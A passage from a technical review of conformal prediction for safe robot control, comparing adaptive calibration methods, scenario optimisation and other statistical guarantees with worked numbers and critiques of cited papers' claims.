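In practice, however, they also keep the level itself between 0 and 1, and the proof then no longer holds. In the example, a miss at 0.0025 would take the level to 0 instead of −0.045. One covered step would bring it back to 0.0025, after which another miss could follow. If errors kept reaching new highs, the robot could miss at every second step. An engineer can avoid this by capping the region but letting the level go negative.

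### Why a correct average does not make a run safe

A bound on the average guarantees little about a short mission. With the same settings, the bound allows two misses in 20 steps, and one miss can cause a collision. The planners described earlier give a stronger guarantee when their assumptions hold, because, with the chosen probability, all their regions are correct throughout a run.

Misses can also cluster at the worst moments. Suppose a robot drives down a corridor that gradually empties, so its predictions keep improving and it has no misses for 180 steps. The level rises from 0.05 to 0.50, and the limit is now roughly the median of past errors. If the robot then turns a corner into a crowd, it can miss 11 times in a row, for well over a second, before the level turns negative. All 11 misses happen in the crowd, but the miss rate over the full 191 steps is 5.8 per cent, which is close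 to the target.

Gibbs and Candès show that coverage is approximately right at most time steps if the shift is small and the prediction algorithm has a certain simple form. But an engineer who can rely on the shift being small could also consider the robust limits from the previous section.

### A drone and a frisbee

Dixit and colleagues built a model predictive controller on these regions. It uses prediction errors from the current run instead of a calibration set. The error of a prediction several steps ahead is not yet known, so the controller scores an older prediction whose outcome has just been observed. It then applies the tightened constraint described earlier to stay clear of the calibrated region.

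The stated aim is for the robot to be safe with probability at least 1 − δ at each time. The theorem proves only that the probability of safety, averaged over T steps, is at least 1 − δ minus a term proportional to 1/T. The proof uses only the one-step regions and assumes that the optimiser finds a solution at every step.

The experiment simulated a drone that had to avoid a thrown frisbee, with 1,000 runs for each δ. The drone replanned 20 times per second, using the last 30 measurements and a combination of ten step sizes. The two baselines were the bootstrap, which estimated the uncertainty by resampling past errors, and an extended Kalman filter, which assumes Gaussian errors.

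| δ | Method | Runs with feasible planning | Frisbee avoided in those runs | Average smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | Adaptive conformal | 83.8% | 99.2% | 2.91 |
| 0.025 | Bootstrap | 87.4% | 100% | 14.2 |
| 0.025 | Kalman filter | 97.1% | 100% | 5.27 |
| 0.05 | Adaptive conformal | 80.9% | 100% | 2.74 |
| 0.05 | Bootstrap | 90.3% | 100% | 4.97 |
| 0.05 | Kalman filter | 97.6% | 100% | 4.25 |

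Dixit and colleagues emphasise that their drone passed closer to the frisbee and so wasted less space. But the success rates leave out the runs in which planning failed. The adaptive method found feasible plans and avoided the frisbee in 83 and 81 per cent of all runs, compared with 97 and 98 per cent for the Kalman filter. Dixit and colleagues attribute the planning failures to sudden changes in region size when the step size is too large, and suggest adding a backup controller.

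Another test applied the regions alone to a simulated double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic. The target was for 10 per cent of the one-step errors to fall outside the regions, but only 0.9 to 2.4 per cent did. The regions were therefore wider than necessary, perhaps because the run was too short for the smaller step sizes to take effect.

### Adjusting the decision instead of the region

A prediction error matters only if it affects what the robot should do. If the predictor misjudges a pedestrian who is walking away behind the robot, the adaptive method still widens its prediction regions, including those in front of the robot. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by calibrating the controller's decisions directly.

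A single number λ sets how boldly the controller acts. At a high λ it might pass close to people, and at a low λ it might slow down or stop. After each step the robot observes a loss l(t) between 0 and 1, for example 1 if it came too close to someone, and updates

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(ε − l(t)),

where ε is the permitted average loss and η the step size. This is the same rule as before, with the loss in place of the miss.

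In the adaptive method, an infinite region ruled out further misses. Here the controller needs a setting that is cautious enough to have the same effect. Huriot and Sibai (2024), in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies*, restate the condition, which is called eventual safety. There must be a value λ_safe and a number of steps K such that, whenever λ stays at or below λ_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most ε, however the surroundings behave. Then for every T ≥ K, if the starting value is not too far below λ_safe,

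average loss ≤ ε + (λ(1) − λ_safe + Kη)/(ηT).

With ε = η = 0.05, λ(1) = 1, λ_safe = 0 and K = 10, the average loss over 1,000 steps is at most 0.05 + 1.5/50 = 0.08. This bound also holds for every sequence of events, but again it limits only the average loss.

Whether eventual safety is realistic depends on the machine and on how the loss is defined. A slow indoor robot can usually stop, and if people walk around it, the loss falls to zero. A car that stops on a motorway is in more danger than before, so the most cautious setting may not be safe. If the loss is 1 whenever someone is within a metre, even a stationary robot in a busy hall can keep incurring it.

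*Conformal Decision Theory* applies the method in simulation to robot navigation on the Stanford Drone Dataset, stock trading and robot manufacturing. Huriot and Sibai combine the method with barrier functions to prevent collisions between agents that decide independently and use black-box models to predict each other's paths.

### Handing over to a learned safe policy

An infinite region is less of a problem if the robot can fall back on another policy. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses this idea in a method called ACoFi. The robot normally follows a task policy that may be unsafe. A neural network, trained with the Hamilton–Jacobi approach described earlier, estimates from camera images how safe the next action is. An ordinary filter switches to a learned safe policy when this estimate falls below a fixed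 threshold.

ACoFi adjusts the threshold during the run. After each action, the network evaluates the new image, and the score is how much the earlier estimate was too optimistic. The adaptive update turns these scores into a limit, which raises the threshold. If the level falls too low, the threshold becomes infinite and the safe policy takes over.

The theorem limits the long-run share of steps in which the task policy leads to a safety value below the required minimum. It does not prove that each step or a whole run is safe, and Huriot and colleagues call it a soft guarantee. The limit also applies to the network's own safety value, not to true safety. If the network fails to detect an obstacle both before and after an action, its two estimates agree and the score is zero. The learned safe policy is not certified either.

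ACoFi was tested in simulation on a car that had to reach goals among fixed and movable obstacles. The task policy was trained with reinforcement learning, and each method had 25 runs of 1,000 steps. The table gives averages per run, and α is the target miss rate.

| Filter | Steps the network rated unsafe | Steps under the safe policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
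| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

At α = 0.2, the car took about a quarter as many unsafe steps with ACoFi as with the fixed threshold, and reached as many goals. With either filter, it reached about 80 per cent fewer goals than with no filter.

Huriot and colleagues also conclude that the task policy meets the safety constraint in at least a share 1 − α of its steps. That does not follow, because the theorem counts violations as a share of all steps. At α = 0.2, the task policy controlled the car for about 576 of the 1,000 steps. If all 200 permitted violations fell in those steps, they would make up 35 per cent of them.

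In a second test, a simpler simulated car drove past two obstacles, with 16 runs per setting and α = 0.2. Under random disturbances to speed and steering that were absent in training, the car averaged 17.8 unsafe steps per run without a filter, 3.4 with a fixed threshold and 2.4 with ACoFi. The runs lasted about 600 steps, so the theorem would have allowed about 120 unsafe steps per run. The low number of unsafe steps is therefore due more to the learned policies and the filter's design than to the guarantee.

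### Counting the damage as well as the misses

The basic update treats a near miss and a serious crash alike. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, replace the miss indicator e with the loss

L = e · (1 + βc),

where c, between 0 and 1, measures how badly the machine has violated its safety constraint, and β sets how much this matters. Their controller learns a model that predicts the safety margin after each action, and requires the predicted margin to exceed the calibrated error limit. A violation can then occur only if the prediction misses.

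The same summation as before shows that the average of L converges to the target α. Since L is at least e, violations occur in at most a fraction α of steps in the long run. The average cost is at most α/β, because L is at least βc whenever there is a violation. Both bounds have versions for a finite number of steps, but neither guarantees that a particular step or a whole run will be free of violations. The proof assumes that prediction errors are bounded and that every state has an available action whose predicted margin exceeds the largest possible error. Wu and colleagues suggest emergency braking or hovering as such an action.

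A severe violation affects the controller for a long time. The experiments mostly used γ = 0.01 and β = 100. With these values and α = 0.1, the worst possible violation lowers the level from 0.1 to about −0.91, and each covered step raises it by only 0.001. The controller then uses its largest safety margin for about 909 steps.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated control problems with changing dynamics, each for 10,000 steps. The tasks rewarded behaviour that led out of the safe set. At the same α, their method had fewer and less costly violations than the standard update in all four. But the extra cost term makes it more cautious at any given α, so it is fairer to compare the methods at settings that give similar results. The table shows some mountain car figures from a single random seed. Lower is better in the last three columns.

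| Update | α | Steps with a violation | Average violation cost | Task cost (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.01 | 0.89% | 0.00023 | −1.94 |
| Standard | 0.1 | 5.98% | 0.00376 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware | 0.1 | 1.53% | 0.00079 | −1.91 |
| Cost-aware | 0.5 | 4.85% | 0.00410 | −2.02 |

The standard update at α = 0.01 beats the cost-aware update at α = 0.1 in all three columns. On this problem, an engineer could have got the same benefit by using the standard update with a smaller α. The cost-aware update may be more useful when violations vary a lot in severity. In one excerpt from a simulated oscillator at α = 0.5, the cost-aware update recovered after one violation, while the standard update had ten in the same period. The cost stayed below its limit in both cost-aware rows of the table, at 0.00079 against a limit of 0.001 and 0.0041 against a limit of 0.005.

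### Safety margins that depend on the state

The methods so far mostly use one error limit for all situations at a given time. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* instead applies the quantile intervals described earlier for runtime monitors to the barrier condition, and corrects them with the adaptive update. The controller chooses actions that keep the lower end of the interval at or above zero, so the robot can pass closer to an obstacle where its motion is easy to predict.

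The paper claims provably safe behaviour with high probability, but its proposition bounds only the one-step coverage averaged over all time steps, as does the theorem of Dixit and colleagues. This bound does not guarantee that each step, or a complete run, is safe with high probability.

In simulation, a mobile robot and a drone had to get past an obstacle under three kinds of random disturbance, with 100 runs for each combination and α = 0.05. A controller that ignored the disturbances never succeeded with the mobile robot and succeeded in 40 to 45 per cent of the drone's runs. The new method and an adaptive method with a symmetric interval both succeeded in every run. A hundred successes in a hundred runs give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent.

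Over 100 runs, the smallest gap between the mobile robot and the obstacle was 0.3 to 0.6 per cent of the obstacle's radius with the new adaptive method, and 1.3 to 1.6 per cent with the adaptive symmetric interval. A typical single-step disturbance was around 1 or 2 per cent of the radius. The paper presents the smaller gap as an advantage, but it leaves almost no room for errors that the simulation did not include.

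### When feedback comes only now and then

All these updates require feedback after every step on whether the prediction was right. A robot that learns from a person's corrections often lacks this feedback, because the person doesn't correct every movement. Zhao, Bajcsy and co-authors developed intermittent quantile tracking for such cases.

The summation argument suggests how an update can cope with missing feedback. Suppose the person checks each step with a known probability p, independently of whether the robot was right. The robot leaves the level unchanged when it gets no feedback, and otherwise uses

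δ(t+1) = δ(t) + (γ/p)(δ − e(t)).

Dividing by p makes up for the unchecked steps, so the expected change is the same as with full feedback. The long-run miss rate still approaches δ, but how quickly it does so now depends partly on chance, because the robot sees only a sample of its misses.

Rare feedback also makes the level much less stable. With p = 0.1 and γ = δ = 0.05, one observed miss lowers the level from 0.05 to −0.425. The robot then needs 17 confirmed hits to bring it back to zero, which takes 170 steps on average. If the robot asks the person for help whenever the region is infinite, it would ask many times after a single miss. A smaller γ would reduce the jump but slow the adaptation.

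People are also more likely to step in when something goes wrong. Suppose a supervisor reports every miss but confirms only one in ten hits, and the robot treats the reports as a random sample. Its true miss rate will settle at about 0.5 per cent instead of 5, making it far more cautious than intended. If the supervisor instead overlooks misses, the robot will miss more often than its target allows, even though the average in its records still matches the target.

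## How does conformal prediction compare with other statistical guarantees?

Adaptive methods make almost no assumptions and guarantee only an average. Conformal prediction is one of several methods that can give stronger guarantees when runs are independent and come from one distribution. To compare them, suppose a team wants to show that at least 95 per cent of a robot's runs are safe, with 99 per cent confidence in the calibration data (δ = 0.05 and β = 0.01).

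### Counting safe runs

If all 59 of 59 runs are safe, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 5 per cent. For 99 per cent confidence it needs 90 safe runs, the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.01. The Clopper–Pearson bound also covers tests with failures. After k failures, the bound is the largest failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability at least β. For 99 per cent confidence, the team needs 130 runs if one fails and 165 if two fail.

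For conformal prediction, Lindemann and colleagues give two formulas that raise the quantile level until the guarantee is calibration-conditional. The first comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded quantities strays from its expectation. It replaces 1 − δ by

1 − δ + √(ln(1/β)/(2K)).

With β = 0.01, the correction is still about 0.048 at K = 1,000, which raises the level from 0.95 to 0.998. The second formula, meant for small δ, adds √(2δ ln(1/β)/K) + 2 ln(1/β)/K, which is about 0.031. The Beta law from the opening section gives the exact answer.

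| Calculation | Fewest runs for a finite limit | Score used as limit with 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Beta law (exact) | 90 | 966th smallest |
| Correction for small δ | 511 | 982nd smallest |
| Hoeffding correction | 961 | 999th smallest |

The gap between 90 and 961 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, not from conformal prediction itself. The inequality allows for a variance of 0.25 per run, that of a fair coin, but an event with a probability of 5 per cent has a variance of only 0.0475. Control papers still use the Hoeffding correction because its formula is simple. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026), for example, applies it to a controller that uses one calibration set throughout its operation. In that paper, the correction must be smaller than δ, which would take at least 922 runs here.

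### A count or a margin

With 90 runs, the exact conformal limit is the largest score, which is negative only if all 90 runs were safe. The two methods therefore accept the same controllers, but the conformal limit also gives a safety margin. Suppose the robot must stay 1 metre from people and its closest pass in 90 runs was 1.3 metres. The team can conclude from the count that at least 95 per cent of runs keep the 1-metre distance, and from the scores that at least 95 per cent keep 1.3 metres. A planner can use the extra 30 centimetres, or the team can reserve them for errors that the calibration missed.

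Clopper–Pearson bounds the failure rate for a threshold fixed in advance, while conformal prediction computes a threshold for a failure rate fixed in advance. The conformal guarantee no longer holds if a team chooses the rate after looking at the scores. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* restores it with a union bound over the K + 1 possible numbers of violations, giving each a share β/(K+1) of the risk. If 34 of 1,000 scores lie above the chosen threshold, the guaranteed failure rate is about 6.5 per cent, compared with 5.0 per cent if the team had chosen the threshold's rank among the scores beforehand.

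The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error of an empirical distribution at all thresholds at once, so it also allows the threshold to be chosen after seeing the data. Its correction is the same 4.8 percentage points, so the guaranteed rate would be 3.4 + 4.8 = 8.2 per cent.

### Designing and certifying on the same data

Conformal prediction and Clopper–Pearson test something already fixed. Scenario optimisation, which Calafiore and Campi developed for robust control, uses one set of samples both to choose a design and to certify it. The engineer looks for the decision that minimises an objective while meeting a constraint under all but a share δ of random conditions. The scenario program enforces the constraint only for K sampled conditions.

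Its guarantee depends on the number of samples that determine the solution. Take the smallest upright rectangle that contains the end points of K runs in the plane. Each of its four sides touches an end point. A new point falls outside the rectangle only if it is the outermost of the K + 1 points on at least one side. At most four points are outermost, and the new point is as likely as any other to be among them, so it falls outside with probability at most 4/(K+1). Guaranteeing 95 per cent coverage on average therefore requires 79 runs.

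In general, a convex program with d decision variables has at most d such supporting samples. The probability, over the draw of the samples, that its solution violates the constraint in at most a share δ of new cases is at least

1 − Σ (from i = 0 to d − 1) of C(K, i) δⁱ (1 − δ)ᴷ⁻ⁱ.

For d = 1 this is 1 − (1 − δ)ᴷ, and the team's task again needs 90 runs. For the rectangle, d = 4 and the task needs 198 runs. If an engineer draws the rectangle from other data and uses conformal prediction only to inflate it, the calibration needs 90 runs, in addition to the data used to draw the rectangle.

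### Which guarantee follows from which?

The argument about the rectangle resembles the rank argument. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) formalizes the connection in both directions.

Conformal prediction can be used to derive a bound on the average violation probability in scenario optimisation. The new sample is added to the K others, the program is solved again, and each sample's constraint value at the solution is used as its score. The marginal conformal guarantee then implies that the average violation probability is at most d/(K+1). This derivation does not recover scenario optimisation's confidence statement.

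The marginal guarantee of conformal prediction can also be derived from scenario optimization, by treating the choice of the conformal limit as a scenario program with one variable. The program discards the r largest of the K scores and finds the smallest number that is at least as large as all the rest. Its average violation probability is (r+1)/(K+1), which is at most δ when r = K − p and p is the usual position ⌈(K+1)(1−δ)⌉. The violation probability follows a Beta distribution. The scenario proof requires independent samples, whereas the rank argument also covers exchangeable ones, so the recovered marginal guarantee is slightly narrower than the original.

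| Starting point | Guarantee recovered | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | Average violation at most d/(K+1) | Convex program, unique solution, exactly d supporting samples, no discarding |
| Scenario optimisation | Marginal coverage | Independent scores without ties, r fixed in advance |
| Scenario optimisation | Beta law for calibration-conditional coverage | The same |

O'Sullivan and colleagues object that Lin and Bansal violated the condition on r for the neural reachable tubes described earlier, because they set the number of discarded samples after seeing the data. However, if the set of states is fixed before the test, the Clopper–Pearson argument gives the same formula and allows an observed count, so the bound still holds in that case.

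*Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) extends the first row of the table to programs that discard samples. A new case can violate the solution only if the program would have discarded it or needed it to determine the solution, had it been in the data. With r discarded samples and at most s needed ones, the average violation probability is at most (r+s)/(K+1). The proof doesn't require convexity, but it does require that removing any sample that is neither discarded nor needed leaves the solution unchanged. The bound again covers only the average violation probability.

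*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* also gives the two methods the same failure rate at a given confidence level, but its formula for that rate cannot be right. For 90 samples and β = 0.01, the formula gives 0.12 per cent, but even if all 90 runs were safe, they would support a bound no lower than 5 per cent.

*Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats the conformal quantile as the single variable of a scenario program, so scenario theory also covers prediction sets with more adjustable parameters. *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses this approach to calibrate several variables together. By the formula above, calibrating four variables instead of one would raise the team's requirement from 90 runs to 198, but the resulting region can fit the data better. *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization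 and Distribution-Free Certification* (2026) puts scenario optimization and conformal prediction into one framework, where the violation probability of a scenario program and the conditional miss rate of a conformal region are the same quantity.

### Control with chance constraints

A chance constraint is a requirement that must hold with a chosen probability, such as "avoid the obstacle with probability 0.95 and use as little energy as possible". Scenario optimisation can guarantee a solution's reliability before the solution is computed, but the number of samples it needs grows with the number of decision variables. A plan with 20 variables would need about 630 samples for the team's task.

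*Conformal Predictive Programming for Chance Constrained Optimization* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this growth by using two sets of samples. On the first set, the optimiser looks for the decision with the lowest objective value for which the required quantile of the constraint values is at most zero. Because the decision depends on those samples, they can't certify it, so the second set is used to compute a conformal limit C on its constraint value. If C is at most zero, the decision passes, however many variables it has and whether or not the problem is convex. The scheme also works with other conformal quantiles, which Zhao and colleagues use to handle distribution shift or to give each class of cases its own guarantee.

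The drawback is that the decision may fail its test. An optimiser that saves energy tends to push the failure rate up to the permitted limit, and a decision that fails in exactly 5 per cent of cases passes a test with 90 samples only 1 per cent of the time. Even with a true failure rate of 1 per cent, it passes only 40 per cent of the time. A larger second set helps. With 1,000 samples, the test allows 34 violations, and a decision that fails in 2.5 per cent of cases passes about 97 per cent of the time. After a failed test, the engineer has to optimise again with a larger margin and should test on new samples. Zhao and colleagues report an advantage over scenario optimisation in their case studies.

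In *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-free Optimal Control of Linear Stochastic Systems*, Vlahakis, Lindemann and colleagues apply the two-set idea to a linear system with noise whose distribution is unknown. They split the state into a planned part and an error that depends only on the noise and a feedback gain, the matrix that turns errors into corrections. Conformal prediction bounds the largest error in a run, and the planner tightens its constraints by that bound.

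The direct method chooses the gain by minimising the error quantiles on the training data. The indirect method calibrates an ellipsoid for the noise, then computes a gain and a second ellipsoid that the error cannot leave as long as the noise stays in the first. The test simulated a double integrator, a point that the controller accelerates along a line, for 100 steps. The state and input constraints each had a target of 95 per cent. Both methods used 100 noise sequences for training and 100 for calibration, and the test used 10,000 new ones.

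| Method | Time to design the gain | Margin taken from the input limit of 1 | State constraint met | Input constraint met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5 minutes | 0.127 | 99.11% | 100% |
| Indirect | 37 seconds | 0.441 | 100% | 100% |

Both methods were more conservative than required. The indirect method gave up nearly half of the available input because its ellipsoid must contain the error for every noise sequence inside the calibrated region. Once the margins were known, planning took less than 0.02 seconds.

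The scenario baseline took a minute and a half to solve a program with 100 scenarios. But 99.9 per cent confidence required at least 5,739 scenarios, which would have taken more than an hour, whereas calibrating on that many sequences took 4 seconds. The comparison is uneven because the 100 calibration sequences support only a marginal guarantee. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the exact calculation requires 135 sequences for each constraint, and the Hoeffding correction that Vlahakis and colleagues mention requires about 1,400. Conformal calibration is still much faster on this problem.

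### PAC-Bayes and distributionally robust optimisation

PAC-Bayes theory, like scenario optimisation, lets an engineer train and certify a model on the same data. The engineer must choose a prior, a probability distribution over the model's parameters, before seeing the data, and the model must draw its parameters at random from a learned distribution. The result is an upper bound on the expected error, which the engineer can minimise directly during training. The bound loosens as training moves the learned distribution further from the prior. The guarantee is calibration-conditional, but it covers only the average error, so it doesn't give a planner a region to avoid.

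Distributionally robust optimisation needs an ambiguity set, which is a set of distributions that contains the true one with confidence 1 − β. A common choice is all distributions within a certain Wasserstein distance of the samples. The method returns a decision that meets the chance constraint under every distribution in the ambiguity set. If the set is large enough to include the deployment distribution, the guarantee still holds despite the distribution shift, as with robust conformal prediction. Lindemann and colleagues know of no formal link between this method and the other two, though they cite early work that uses conformal prediction to build the ambiguity set.

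### One failure in a million

For a failure rate of one in a million, the marginal guarantee needs 999,999 calibration runs. To reach 99 per cent confidence, the exact calculation needs 4.6 million runs without a failure. The correction for small δ needs about 26 million, and the Hoeffding correction needs 2.3 trillion. If a run takes ten minutes, 4.6 million runs take one robot almost 88 years, and any change to the controller requires starting again.

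A simulator can produce the runs, and at one second per run, 1,000 processors would finish in under an hour and a half. But the result would then describe the simulator, not necessarily the real system. The robust limit for total variation is finite only for shifts smaller than δ, so the total variation distance between the simulated and real score distributions would have to be less than one in a million. Confirming this from data alone would take at least as many real runs as the simulation was meant to replace.

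Simulating dangerous conditions more often saves fewer runs than one might expect, because ordinary conditions still need extensive testing. If one run in 1,000 takes place in fog, a failure rate of one in 2,000 in fog adds only one failure in two million runs to the total, and about 9,200 safe foggy runs would show that the rate is no higher than that. But the other 99.9 per cent of runs take place in clear conditions, where the failure rate must still be shown to be below about one in two million.

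Smoothness assumptions can reduce the number of simulated runs needed. Liu and colleagues review tools such as DryVR and GoTube, which estimate how quickly neighbouring trajectories separate and use that estimate to enlarge each run into a tube. If the estimate is right, one run covers a neighbourhood of starting states.

Dividing the system into components usually increases the number of runs needed. Calafiore proves that when calibrated parts must all hold, their failure probabilities add up, and so do their risks of a misleading sample. To keep the total to one failure in a million, a robot that needs its camera, predictor and controller to work would have to limit each to one in three million. That takes about 17 million tests per component without a failure, at 99 per cent overall confidence. Component tests can be much cheaper than complete runs, but they must still be independent.

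Calafiore's simulated example shows how loose the sum can be. He calibrated a four-step prediction on 120 cases, and the limits for each step added up to a failure probability of 22 per cent, with at least 91 per cent confidence. The actual probability averaged about 6 per cent over 1,000 calibration sets. Much of the gap comes from requiring high confidence with so few cases, since the ranks he used imply an average failure probability of at most 8.3 per cent. If the errors at the four steps were independent, the guarantee would improve only to 20.3 per cent.

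Redundancy is the one arrangement that sharply reduces the number of tests needed. If a robot crashes only when two detectors both fail, and their failures are independent, limiting each detector's failure rate to one in 1,000 limits the crash rate to one in a million. About 5,300 tests without a failure would be enough for each detector. But this calculation requires independence. If low sun blinds both detectors in one run in 10,000, the crash rate is at least a hundred times the target, and there is a 59 per cent chance that no such run occurs among the 5,300 tests.
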